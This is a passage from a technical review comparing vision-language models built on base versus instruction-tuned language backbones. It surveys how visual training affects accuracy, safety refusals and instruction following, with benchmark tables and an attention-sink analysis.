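The most direct way to measure what an instruction-tuned backbone contributes is to build the same vision-language model twice, once from a base model and once from its tuned counterpart. The difference between the finished models is the quantity $S_1(I)-S_1(B)$ defined earlier. Researchers have run this experiment several times since 2023. In the largest comparison, the two versions were about equally accurate, but in smaller ones the version with the tuned backbone did better on some tests.

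### Llama 2 against Vicuna

Karamcheti and colleagues made this comparison in a series of experiments that changed one component at a time in their own reproduction of LLaVA-1.5. For the backbone experiment, they replaced Vicuna v1.5 with its base model, Llama 2, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They kept the image encoder, the 665,000 training examples, their order and the learning rate the same.

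The twelve benchmarks have different scales, so the researchers could not simply average the scores. They expressed each score as a distance from the mean of all the models in their study, measured in standard deviations, and averaged these distances:

$$Z(m)=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{b=1}^{12}\frac{s_b(m)-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}.$$

Here $s_b(m)$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' scores on that benchmark. A one-point gap therefore counts for more when the models' scores on a benchmark are close together.

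A significance test on the normalized scores gave $p=0.35$. If the choice of backbone had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. The researchers had set their threshold at 0.01, so they found no significant difference. Six of the twelve benchmarks show the pattern.

| Benchmark | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
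| GQA (short answers about scenes) | 62.57 | 62.44 | 63.17 | 63.12 |
| VizWiz (photographs, some questions unanswerable) | 54.33 | 55.98 | 56.37 | 57.55 |
| RefCOCO (locating an object) | 64.08 | 65.24 | 68.98 | 68.53 |
| TallyQA (counting) | 61.63 | 59.22 | 63.26 | 62.54 |
| POPE (is this object in the image?) | 86.57 | 86.74 | 87.00 | 86.91 |
| VSR (true or false, spatial relations) | 51.47 | 63.67 | 70.05 | 65.71 |

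On eleven of the twelve benchmarks, the gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna was at most 2.5 points at either model size. On VSR, Llama 2 led by 12 points at 7 billion parameters but trailed by 4 at 13 billion. The 7B Vicuna score on VSR is also suspect. A model that always gives the more common answer gets about 51%, and many of the study's other 7B models got exactly 51.47%. Those models probably gave the same answer to every question. If Vicuna did too, the 12-point gap is weak evidence of how well either model understands spatial relations.

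The study also compares a second pair of backbones from a different developer, Mistral 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct. The base version scored higher on nine of the twelve benchmarks, always by less than 1.5 points, and the tuned version led by 2.8 points on counting. This is again close to a tie, so the Llama 2 result is less likely to be specific to Vicuna.

### Longer answers and invented details

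When Karamcheti and colleagues read the models' free-form answers, they found that the versions built on tuned backbones were wordier, less specific and more likely to hallucinate, meaning to describe something that isn't in the image. In one example, the Vicuna version wrongly added that a man in the picture was holding a knife. The researchers also showed both models a picture of the Great Wall of China and asked about the history of the place. The Vicuna version described an unnamed fortress or palace where significant events had probably taken place, while the Llama 2 version named the wall and gave its length and dates.

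The evidence that Vicuna made hallucination worse is thin. It consists of examples, without a count, and the two versions score almost the same on POPE, the benchmark for hallucination. Both findings can be right, because POPE consists of yes/no questions about single objects and so cannot detect a model that answers them correctly but adds invented details to a long description. The Great Wall example also does not show the difference in length, since the Llama 2 answer is slightly longer.

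The prompts could also explain any difference in style. Karamcheti and colleagues gave the Vicuna version its usual system prompt, which calls for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", and gave the Llama 2 version none. A model trained with an instruction to be detailed may well write more, whatever its backbone. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the backbone, the researchers would have had to train both versions with the same prompt.

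### What a tie can and cannot establish

A non-significant result does not show that two models are equal. The researchers had two pairs of models and report one training run of each model, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between random starts. The test could have missed a real effect of a point or two, but probably not a large and consistent one. When they trained for two passes through the data instead of one, the RefCOCO score rose from 64.1 to 71.2 and the test found a significant overall improvement ($p=0.005$). The backbone comparison is therefore decent evidence against a big advantage for either backbone on these benchmarks, but weak evidence about a small one.

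The label "base" describes only the model that the Llama 2 version started from. Before testing, that version had already trained on hundreds of thousands of instructions with answers, including 40,000 ShareGPT conversations, roughly a third as many as Vicuna v1.5 had trained on. Its answer about the Great Wall begins with "Certainly!", much as a chatbot's would.

The experiment thus compares one round of instruction tuning with two. One would expect a tie from Kung and Peng's text-only result for LLaMA and Alpaca. A modest reading is that a developer who is going to train on 665,000 varied instructions anyway gains little accuracy by starting from a backbone that has already had light instruction tuning. The result does not show that a vision-language model can do without instruction tuning altogether.

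Karamcheti and colleagues therefore used base models for their final model family, Prism. A second experiment led them to attach a condition about safety to this choice.

### Removing the text-only conversations

The ShareGPT conversations are the only safety data in the training mixture. They contain no images, so they might interfere with visual learning. Karamcheti and colleagues retrained the 7B models without these conversations, starting from both Vicuna and Llama 2.

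Average performance across the twelve benchmarks improved very slightly, and not significantly ($p=0.14$), but scores on VizWiz dropped sharply. The Vicuna version fell from 54.3 to 44.8 and the Llama 2 version from 56.0 to 43.6. VizWiz includes questions that nobody could answer from the photograph, and ChatGPT's conversations include many replies in which it declines to answer. The conversations may have taught the models to admit when they could not tell, although the study did not test this explanation.

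Karamcheti and colleagues then gave the models openly offensive prompts, mostly about race, nationality and gender. The Llama 2 version trained without the ShareGPT conversations gave a plainly racist answer to a racist question, while the version trained with them gave a somewhat more restrained one. The researchers concluded that including the conversations is important for providing at least minimal safeguards, especially in models built from base backbones.

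If that word is right, it implies that some of Vicuna's refusals survived training on images, which is the most interesting part of the result. But the paper gives examples and no rates, and the researchers call their exploration cursory. They also note that the models could produce toxic text even with the conversations in the mixture. A single racist answer doesn't show how often a model gives such answers, or whether the Vicuna version would have done much better on a few hundred prompts.

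Testing the claim takes four models, because it concerns two choices at once. Let $R(B,+)$ be the share of harmful requests that the model with a base backbone refuses after training with the conversations, and $R(B,-)$ the share without them, with $I$ again standing for the tuned backbone. The claim is that

$$\big[R(B,+)-R(B,-)\big]-\big[R(I,+)-R(I,-)\big]>0,$$

or in words, that the conversations add more refusals to the base version than to the tuned one. Karamcheti and colleagues trained all four of these models and released the weights, including those of the models they knew to give racist answers. Anyone could therefore measure the four rates, ideally alongside over-refusal on a test such as XSTest. The prompts would again need attention, because a gap between the two backbones could come from Vicuna's system prompt alone, as the earlier result for Pythia suggests.

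The direction of the finding is at least plausible. Without the ShareGPT data, the Llama 2 version is much like the LLaMA model that Bianchi and colleagues tuned without safety examples. It was trained on over 600,000 helpful answers about images and nothing that would teach it to refuse. A version built on Llama 2-Chat, which had heavier safety training, might have kept more refusals than the Vicuna version, or it might have lost more because it started with more.

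### Two studies in which the tuned backbone did better

Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *MLAN*, reached a different conclusion about accuracy. MLAN is a visual instruction tuning method in which three quarters of the examples contain no image. The researchers kept LLaVA's encoder and two-layer projector, used the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B as backbones, and trained the projector on 558,000 captions. They then trained on 186,000 instructions, taking the text-only ones from the full version of the task collection that Kung and Peng had used and the ones with images from Vision-Flan, a set of 187 visual tasks.

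In one experiment, researchers replaced the base version of Llama 3.2 3B with Meta's Instruct version. The average score rose from 64.50 to 67.74 on text benchmarks and from 59.13 to 60.98 on five image benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the Instruct model has already learned the instruction format, so the later training differs less from its earlier training.

This result is less secure than the tie it seems to contradict. It rests on one pair of models at one size, with no significance test. The Instruct model may already have been better on text before it saw any images, since the study does not give its earlier scores. The 1.85-point gain on images is small compared with the 3.4 points that the 3B model's image score fell when the same researchers cut the number of different tasks by a quarter and kept the number of examples fixed.

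A larger gap appears in *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), a study of how the form of instruction tuning affects hallucination. The researchers took base models and tuned them on 29,000 instructions in one of two ways. One was standard instruction tuning. In the other, they placed a relevant passage $c$ between the instruction $i$ and the response $r$, and still computed the loss on the response only:

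$$-\sum_k \log p_\theta(r_k\mid i,c,r_{<k}).$$

With standard tuning, the model has to produce the facts from memory, while here it can find them in the passage. The researchers then used the same LLaVA-style training to turn each tuned model into a vision-language model. They also trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model this way.

| Llama 3.1 8B backbone | MMBench | ScienceQA | MME | GQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
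| Base | 54.4 | 75.1 | 1522.6 | 62.7 |
| Tuned on 29,000 instructions, no passages | 68.6 | 78.4 | 1526.1 | 63.4 |
| Tuned on 29,000 instructions with passages | 70.2 | 79.1 | 1534.4 | 64.1 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 70.3 | 74.2 | 1544.4 | 63.5 |

The figures in the last row come from LLaVA-MORE, a separate project, so differences in training may have affected them. The first two rows make a cleaner comparison. A small amount of text instruction tuning raised the MMBench score by 14 points and only slightly affected MME and GQA. MMBench is a multiple-choice test, and the base version may have had trouble giving its answer in the expected form. That cannot fully explain the gap, because ScienceQA is also multiple-choice and the gap there is only 3 points. With a single run of each model, it is hard to rule out that something unusual happened to the base version on MMBench.

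The same study shows that the kind of instruction tuning a backbone received can still affect the model after visual training. Models whose backbones had learned to use passages did better on most of the hallucination measures. With a Llama 2 backbone, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 9.3% to 7.3% on one benchmark. On another, where a language model graded open-ended answers and was instructed to penalise invented details heavily, the score rose from 53.4 to 70.9. Under the original grading instructions it rose only from 66.3 to 72.1, so much of the advantage depended on how severely the grader penalised hallucination.

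These gains may help to explain the wordy Vicuna answers. In detailed captions, the accuracy of the standard-tuned version dropped more towards the end, where a wordy model guesses most. Among the text-only models, those with standard tuning attended more to their own earlier words and less to the passage. A backbone that has learned to answer from memory may also do so when given images. The hallucination tests show that one form of tuning is better than another, but they included no version built directly on a base model, so they don't show whether standard tuning is worse than none.

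### Why the results differ

One likely reason is the difference in the amount of training on images. Karamcheti and colleagues used over 600,000 instructions with images, while only about 46,500 of the 186,000 examples in the MLAN recipe have images. With more training on images, a base backbone has far more opportunity to catch up with a tuned one, and the tuned one has more opportunity to lose whatever set it apart.

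*Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, a different group from MLAN's) provides some support for this. Tu, Zhao and colleagues built LLaVA-style models from LLaMA and Vicuna, and from Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, using only 80,000 visual instructions. On POPE, averaged over its three versions, the LLaMA model scored 61.1 and the Vicuna model 72.3, while the Llama 2 model scored 58.9 and the Llama 2-Chat model 62.7. Karamcheti and colleagues used about eight times as much instruction data and found a gap of 0.2 points on the same benchmark, with scores near 87. The setups also differ in other ways, including the projector and the version of Vicuna, but the pattern is what one would expect if a tuned backbone mainly provides a head start.

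The instruction-tuned models did not lead on every test in *Sight Beyond Text*; the base versions did better at writing captions. On one set of photographs, the Llama 2 model had a CIDEr score of 65.1 and the Llama 2-Chat model 57.4. CIDEr rewards overlap with short captions written by people, so a chatty description loses points even if it is accurate. On VQAv2, which requires answers of a word or two, all the models scored around 15%, compared with 77% in the study by Karamcheti and colleagues. The 80,000 training examples consisted of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning, so the models had never learned to give short answers. With so little variety in the training data, benchmark scores largely reflect which backbone's usual style of answer suits the format.

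Familiarity with the benchmarks may also matter, because a general ability to follow instructions should help more on unfamiliar tasks. The LLaVA-1.5 mixture contains training questions from VQAv2, GQA and RefCOCO, all of which Karamcheti and colleagues used as tests, so both of their versions had been trained on those tasks with the same wording. The MLAN researchers, by contrast, kept all their test datasets out of training, which included removing ScienceQA from Vision-Flan. Familiarity is only a partial explanation, because Vicuna had no consistent lead on the benchmarks missing from the LLaVA-1.5 mixture either.

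The tuned models also differ. Vicuna v1.5 had only light tuning, while Llama 3.2 Instruct is a year newer and is its developer's own finished chat model. If Llama 3.2 Instruct learned more from its tuning than Vicuna did, it had more to contribute to the vision-language model. The text-heavy mixture in the MLAN recipe may also have helped it retain what it had learned.

No study here varied any of these factors while comparing both kinds of backbone, so the ranking of the explanations is guesswork. A useful experiment would be to train base and Instruct versions of one recent model on, say, 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 visual instructions and see whether the gap closes as the data grows.

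### Truthfulness and ethics after visual training

For the better-known result in *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu and colleagues removed the image encoder and projector after visual training and tested the language model alone on text. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and Ethics, which tests knowledge of basic moral concepts. Each cell in the table gives the score in per cent before and after visual training that updated all the backbone's weights.

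| Backbone | Ethics | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 7B | 50.4 → 59.1 | 34.1 → 35.8 | 27.5 → 29.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 66.6 → 60.4 | 47.0 → 35.8 | 45.4 → 29.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8 → 65.4 | 38.9 → 40.2 | 32.3 → 31.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 58.5 → 65.2 | 44.6 → 41.0 | 43.3 → 35.5 |

Tu and colleagues emphasised the gains of the base models. Llama 2 gained almost 20 points on Ethics and scored higher than Meta's released Llama 2-Chat, although the visual data was not designed to teach ethics. Models that were already tuned gained little and often lost points. The researchers acknowledged this limit, but their title's claim that multimodal training "enhances" truthfulness and ethics fits the base models much better than the tuned ones.

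The scores after training matter more for choosing a backbone. LLaMA and Vicuna started 16 points apart on Ethics and finished 1.3 points apart. On both forms of TruthfulQA they finished within 0.1 points of each other. Llama 2 and its chat version also finished nearly level on the two multiple-choice tests, but the chat version kept a 4-point lead on written answers. Visual training narrowed the gap between the base model and the tuned model partly by raising the base model's scores and partly by lowering the tuned model's. It used 80,000 examples, so the tuned model's advantage on text can disappear quickly, even while it remains on image benchmarks such as POPE.

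The results were different with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Llama 2 stayed at about 46% on Ethics and Llama 2-Chat at about 59%, so the original gap remained. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, Llama 2 rose to 46.0, slightly above the chat version's 44.6. But the models also learned less about images with LoRA. The Llama 2 version scored about 51% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, so preserving its old behaviour was of limited value because it had barely learned the new task.

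Tu and colleagues also trained models on the same instructions and answers without the images. These models did almost as well on the text tests, and including the images added about 2.5 points on average. Most of the gain in the base models therefore came from training on well-written answers, as in ordinary instruction tuning. The experiment supports the earlier point about Llama 2 in the study by Karamcheti and colleagues, because it shows that visual instruction tuning can give a base model much of the benefit of text instruction tuning.

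The type of text also mattered. Conversations helped most on Ethics, where 20,000 of them raised Llama 2's score by about 15 points, while detailed descriptions and reasoning helped more on TruthfulQA. Neither test measures refusal. A model can pick the right moral judgement from a list and still write a racist joke when asked, so the gains on Ethics are not evidence that visual training makes a model safer to deploy.

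### From text instructions to images

Instruction tuning on text can help a vision-language model only if some of what the model learns from text carries over to images. Tu and colleagues tested for this transfer in *MLAN* by training their base models on text instructions alone, image instructions alone, and a mixture, with 186,000 examples in each case.

| Training after the caption stage | 3B: text | 3B: images | 8B: text | 8B: images |
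|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58.81 | 42.59 | 66.52 | 49.61 |
| Text instructions only | 64.89 | 46.95 | 72.05 | 52.55 |
| Image instructions only | 55.14 | 57.61 | 63.08 | 54.77 |
| Three quarters text, one quarter images | 64.50 | 59.13 | 71.57 | 62.25 |

Text instructions alone raised the image score by 3 to 4 points. Some of that gain is probably due to format, because before instruction tuning the models answered every question in POPE and MME with the same word, and just learning to respond to the question would raise their scores. Images raised the 3B model's score much more, by 15 points.

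The results on the training mixture give stronger evidence. For the 8B model, replacing three quarters of the image examples with text increased the image score from 54.8 to 62.3 and avoided the loss on text that came with training on images alone. For the 3B model, the researchers varied the share of text in steps of 12.5%. The first step sharply raised scores on both kinds of benchmark. With more text, text scores kept rising, while image scores peaked and then declined slightly.

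The advantage was smaller against more conventional mixtures. A mixture with 25% text, the proportion used to train Cambrian-1, gave the 8B model an image score of 62.6, marginally above the text-heavy version. The text-heavy version led by almost 4 points on text benchmarks. It also trained on about 60 million tokens rather than about 101 million, because it used fewer images and each image takes up 576 tokens. Text instructions can therefore replace many of the image examples with little loss, at least on broad tests of question answering. The researchers did not test captioning or reading text in images, where there is less reason to expect text instructions to help.

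These results also make the backbone swap in the same study easier to interpret. An Instruct backbone has already been trained on text instructions before visual training begins. A base backbone in the MLAN recipe gets 140,000 text instructions during visual training and still performs slightly worse than the Instruct one.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, went further and left out instructions about images altogether. Their method, ViFT, trains the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on image captions and text-only instructions. The captions teach it to describe images, and the text instructions are meant to maintain its ability to solve tasks.

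It turned out that the model did not combine the two abilities well by itself. The researchers therefore added a step when the model answers a question. They run the network once on the text question $q$ alone and once on the question together with the image $v$, and add the internal states of the question's tokens:

$$h'(v,q)=\alpha\,h(v,q)+\beta\,h(q).$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ or $0.15$, this pushes the model slightly towards how it would treat the same question in plain text. They apply it only in the upper half of the layers.

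With this step, ViFT scored 24.0 on MathVision, a test of math problems with pictures, and 82.2 on LLaVABench, a test of open-ended conversation about images. LLaVA-OneVision, a strong open model of the time trained on millions of visual instructions, scored 18.1 and 81.0. On MathVista, which has more questions about everyday images and charts, ViFT scored 49.2, well below LLaVA-OneVision's 58.3.

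Removing the text instructions lowered the LLaVABench score from 82.2 to 65.7, and removing the added step instead lowered it to 59.1. The text instructions contributed something the model could use on images, though much of this was unavailable without the added step. These results suggest weaker transfer than the MLAN results do. The difference makes sense, because the MLAN models had tens of thousands of image instructions from which to learn the connection between text instructions and images.

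When Liu and colleagues added a small set of simple questions about images to ViFT's training data, its MathVista score rose to 55.4, but its MathVision score fell from 24.0 to 20.5. They suspect that the short answers in the new data interfered with the backbone's tendency to reason at length. They didn't train a version from base Qwen2.5, so the effect of using an instruction-tuned backbone can't be determined from the study. ViFT and LLaVA-OneVision also use different backbones, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

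### The comparisons side by side

All of these backbones date from 2023 and 2024 and have between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Karamcheti and colleagues say their findings may not hold for models with 70 billion or more. The table also has no refusal rate. The only experiment here that looked at harmful requests relied on examples, so the evidence about accuracy is considerably better than the evidence about safety.

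| Study | Backbones | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karamcheti and colleagues, backbone swap | Llama 2 and Vicuna v1.5, 7B and 13B | Accuracy on 12 image benchmarks | No significant difference ($p=0.35$) |
| Karamcheti and colleagues, without text-only conversations | Llama 2 and Vicuna v1.5, 7B | Accuracy; examples of replies to offensive prompts | Little change on average, large loss on VizWiz; racist answer from the Llama 2 version |
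| Tu and colleagues, *MLAN* | Llama 3.2 3B, base and Instruct | Average accuracy on text and on images | Instruct ahead by 3.2 points on text and 1.9 on images |
| *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* | Llama 3.1 8B, base and tuned on 29,000 instructions | Accuracy on four image benchmarks | Tuned version ahead by 14 points on MMBench and by 3 or less on ScienceQA and GQA; MME nearly equal |
| Tu and colleagues, *Sight Beyond Text* | LLaMA and Vicuna; Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, all 7B | Truthfulness and ethics on text; image benchmarks | Nearly equal on multiple-choice text tests after full training; tuned versions ahead on POPE, behind on captions |
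| Liu and colleagues, ViFT | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct only | Visual mathematics; conversation about images | Competitive without visual instructions, but only with an added step at answering time |

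## Instruction following before and after visual training

To measure what visual training does to an instruction-tuned model, which backbone swaps don't show, researchers give the same text instructions to the backbone and to the vision-language model built from it. The change in score is $S_1(I)-S_0(I)$, as defined earlier. The score falls in most of these comparisons, by an amount that depends on the backbone and on the training data, especially the form of the answers in that data.

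### Classification with reversed labels

Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared instruction following before and after visual training using models based on LLaVA-1.5. They replaced its Vicuna backbone with Llama 2-Chat 7B in one version and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in another, and kept the same type of image encoder and projector. Training updated the projector and the backbone. The test inputs contained no images.

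The test uses nine existing classification datasets with two classes each. In one, the model has to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt states which word to output for each class, and the researchers vary those words, a technique called verbalizer manipulation.

| Type of label | Required output for a positive review | Required output for a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive | negative |
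| Neutral | foo | bar |
| Unnatural | negative | positive |

A model can do well with natural labels by relying on learned associations, without using the stated rule. With neutral labels it has to use the rule, and with unnatural labels it has to override those associations, much like with the unusual instructions that Farajidizaji and Raina gave to language models. The full test has about 89,000 prompts, half of them with neutral labels.

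Shiono and colleagues score each reply by its overlap with the required label. Precision $P$ is the share of the reply's words that belong to the label, and recall $R$ is the share of the label's words that appear in the reply. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose that the required label is "positive" and the model replies, "the movie review is positive." The scoring program drops the full stop and the word "the", which leaves four words, one of them correct. Precision is then 1/4 and recall is 1, so

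$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.25\times 1}{0.25+1}=0.4.$$

The model classified the review correctly but received less than half the credit. A $k$-word reply that includes the correct one-word label once has an F1 of $2/(k+1)$. A model that always gave the right label in a six-word sentence would score 0.29, less than the average of 0.5 for a model that picked one of the two labels at random and wrote nothing else. A fall in F1 can therefore mean that the model has become wordier, that it picks the wrong label more often, or both.

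Instruction-following scores fell markedly after training on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the dataset that GPT-4 generated for the first LLaVA. In one example, the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative" as an answer. Llama 2-Chat answered "positive" before visual training and "The sentiment of the movie review is positive" afterwards.

Shiono and colleagues interpret the models' recall as a sign that they could still produce the correct answer but did not follow the required format. This explanation fits the Llama 3.1 version (66.9% recall) better than the Llama 2 version (49.9%). About half of the Llama 2 version's replies did not contain the required label in any form, so shortening them would not have fixed them. The researchers did not report recall for the backbones before visual training, so it is unclear how many of these errors came from that training.

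### Replacing the photographs with descriptions

The decline could come from the images or from the kind of answers in the training data. To separate these causes, Shiono and colleagues built four small training sets from the same 5,000 photographs. GPT-4V first described each photograph. GPT-4 then wrote a question about it and an answer that obeyed a format instruction, such as writing in lower case. The format instructions came from a sample of 100 from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. GPT-4 wrote a second answer without regard to the format instruction.

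Two of the sets contain the photographs, and two contain written descriptions instead. In each pair, one set includes the format instructions and answers that follow them, and the other omits the instructions and uses the ordinary answers.

Models trained with format instructions scored higher than those trained without them, whether they saw photographs or descriptions. Llama 2-Chat's instruction following also declined after training on descriptions without format instructions, so images are not necessary for such a decline. Only the Llama 2-Chat version trained on descriptions with format instructions did not decline. The version trained on photographs with the same instructions and answers did, which suggests that images also contribute to the decline.

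The researchers then added the 5,000 photographs with format instructions to LLaVA-Instruct-150K, making up about 3% of the combined data. F1 rose for both backbones, but recall rose much more for Llama 2-Chat (from 49.9% to 59.8%) than for Llama 3.1 (from 66.9% to 67.4%). The Llama 3.1 version had evidently learned to leave out the words around the label, while the Llama 2 version also gave the right label more often.

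The repair did little visible harm to performance on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended questions about images. The Llama 2 version's score fell from 50.4 to 49.4, and the Llama 3.1 version's rose from 45.4 to 49.0. The benchmark has only 60 questions and a language model grades the answers, so neither change is strong evidence of a real difference.

The added examples taught rules about letter case or required keywords, while the test is about choosing labels, so the improvement did not come from practising the test. Better examples might help more, since only 83 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand had answers that followed the format instruction.

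LLaVA-Instruct-150K is easy to improve in this way because the researchers inspected it and found no explicit format instructions. The later LLaVA-1.5 mixture includes many, such as the line that asks for a single word or phrase. A later experiment with that mixture also found a large decline, although these instructions might be expected to make it smaller.

### Replies that are too short

LLaVA's conversational data made the models in this study too wordy. *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier described the opposite problem. Most datasets of visual questions supply answers of a few words, and a model trained on them may answer just as briefly when a user wants an explanation. InstructBLIP led many benchmarks at the time but ranked second to last in a public comparison based on users' ratings. Its developers had added requests for short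 answers to the training prompts. According to Chen and colleagues, so many of the training answers were short that the model answered briefly whether or not the prompt requested it.

They called this side effect a "multi-modal alignment tax" and defined it as the total loss over $n$ tasks:

$$\Delta P=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(P_{T_i}(f_{\text{LLM}})-P_{T_i}(f_{\text{MLLM}})\big).$$

Here $P_{T_i}$ is the score on task $T_i$, $f_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model and $f_{\text{MLLM}}$ is the same model after visual instruction tuning. Unlike the usual alignment tax, this loss comes from adding vision to the model. The definition covers any ability, but the experiments focus on "politeness", the score a reward model gives to the replies.

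Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the loss by rewriting the training answers. They used a language model and simple text edits to make well-written responses worse, then trained a vision-language model called Polite Flamingo to restore the originals. Polite Flamingo then expanded the short answers in 37 datasets, and about 970,000 examples remained after filtering. Compared with a model trained on these examples, one trained on the original short answers was slightly more accurate on visual questions but much less polite, so a developer who looked only at benchmark accuracy would choose the short answers even though users like them less.

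A vision-language model's replies can change in style even when its language model is frozen. In one stage of training, Chen and colleagues trained only the part that connects the language model to the image encoder, and the replies still became less polite. Their explanation is that the image vectors enter the language model before the text and can act like a learned prompt. If so, the language model should behave as before when there is no image, and a text-only test like the one by Shiono and colleagues would miss the change.

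Politeness is a poor measure of instruction following, since a long, courteous reply to "Answer in one word" doesn't follow the instruction. In both studies, models learn the usual form of their training answers and apply it too widely. Models trained on full sentences write sentences when told to give a label, while those trained on short answers stay brief when users want more.

### Rewriting the data in the backbone's own style

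Even answers of a suitable length may use different words and sentence patterns from those the backbone usually produces. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* proposes that this mismatch makes the backbone change more than necessary. In 2023, the researchers had each backbone rewrite the answers in 158,000 visual conversations in its own style. The backbone then checked whether each new answer had the same meaning, and the researchers kept the original if it did not.

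The benefit was very small on text-only conversation. LLaVA-7B's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies out of 10, rose from 5.98 to 6.04, and QwenVL's rose from 4.89 to 5.01. The gain was larger on LLaVA-Bench, where LLaVA-7B's score rose from 63.4 to 67.5.

Rewriting can also improve answers in ways unrelated to style, so the researchers trained each model on conversations rewritten by the other model's backbone. LLaVA-7B then scored 63.8 on LLaVA-Bench, almost the same as with the original data. This supports the idea that the match in style matters for open-ended questions about images. They did not repeat this check on text. They also did not rewrite the short answers, which make up most of the visual examples, so the experiment covers only part of the possible mismatch.

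### Extracting the language part of released models

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, tested released vision-language models. They copied each model's language module weights, input embeddings and output layer into a text-only model, and confirmed that the copy produced the same output scores on text as the original language module. They could then run the extracted model and a comparable language model through the same text tests, with the same chat template and no worked examples.

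The main test was IFEval, scored by strict prompt-level accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed 390 of the 541 prompts (72.1%). The language part of Qwen2.5-VL 7B passed 338 (62.5%), which is 9.6 points lower. It failed 91 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had passed, and passed 39 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed. In the 91 new failures, it most often broke rules about punctuation, usually an instruction to avoid commas, and next most often rules about length.

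The loss was selective. Qwen2.5-VL scored only 2.1 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 14.2 points higher on a coding test. It scored 14.3 points lower on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that require written reasoning. Choi and colleagues group GSM8K with IFEval as "format-sensitive" because a program has to find the final answer in the reply. But they used a flexible setting that looks for the answer within free text, so some of the lower maths score may reflect weaker reasoning.

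Qwen2.5-VL's developers may not have started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself, so the gap between the two finished models is only an approximate before-and-after measurement. To see whether further training usually causes such a gap, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a related text-only model that the same developers built for very long documents.

| Test | Text-only relative | Qwen2.5-VL |
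|---|---:|---:|
| IFEval | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| GSM8K (maths) | +5.5 | −14.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | −2.2 | −11.2 |

The figures are differences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They show that a developer can train a related model further without losing instruction following, but the two models' training differed in much more than whether it included images.

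Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct once with images and the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, and once with Tülu, a collection of text-only instructions. Both runs used the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. The starting model scored 59.9 on IFEval. The vision run fell to 36.8 after 1,000 steps and ended at 43.6 after 10,000, while the text-only run fell to 53.1 and ended at 55.8.

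The vision run lost 16 points even though the LLaVA-1.5 mixture contains text-only conversations and many format instructions. There are only a few kinds of format instruction in the mixture, so the model may have learned to follow those without getting better at following instructions in general. The 5,000 examples that Shiono and colleagues added were more varied, with 100 different instructions.

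### Attention sinks

Choi and colleagues trace the loss to a pattern inside the language model. When the model processes a token, each of its attention heads looks back over the earlier positions and gives each one a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The weight of position $p$ depends on its logit,

$$\ell_p=\frac{(W_q\xi_q)\cdot(W_k\xi_p)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $\xi_q$ is the internal state at the current token, $\xi_p$ the state at position $p$, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, and $d_h$ is the length of the vectors they produce. A higher logit means a larger weight.

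Many attention heads put most of their weight on one position near the beginning of the text, often the first token, whatever that token is. This position, called an attention sink, takes up attention that the head would otherwise spread over irrelevant words. Choi and colleagues suggest that a strong sink keeps the remaining attention stable, and that a model needs this stability to track exact requirements such as a word count or a required phrase.

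Visual training changes $W_q$ and $W_k$. The effect of a given change on a token's attention logit grows with the size of the token's internal state, and the state at the sink contains a few extremely large numbers. The same change can therefore move the sink's logit much more than the others, so that it is no longer the largest.

The mathematics gives a limit on the damage. If $a$ is the weight on the sink before visual training, its lead is

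$$G=\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Let $B$ be the largest shift, caused by training, in the difference between the sink's logit and any other. After training, all the other positions together receive at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{G-B}}$$

of the weight. With $G=3$ and $B=0.4$, that is 7%, so the sink survives. If $B$ is larger than $G$, the formula no longer guarantees the sink even half of the weight.

Some newer backbones limit the effect of very large internal states. Qwen3 does this by dividing the vectors $W_q\xi_q$ and $W_k\xi_p$ by their own size in each head before multiplying them, but Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 do not. Olmo-3 applies the division to all the heads in a layer together, which can leave the weaker heads with hardly any sink.

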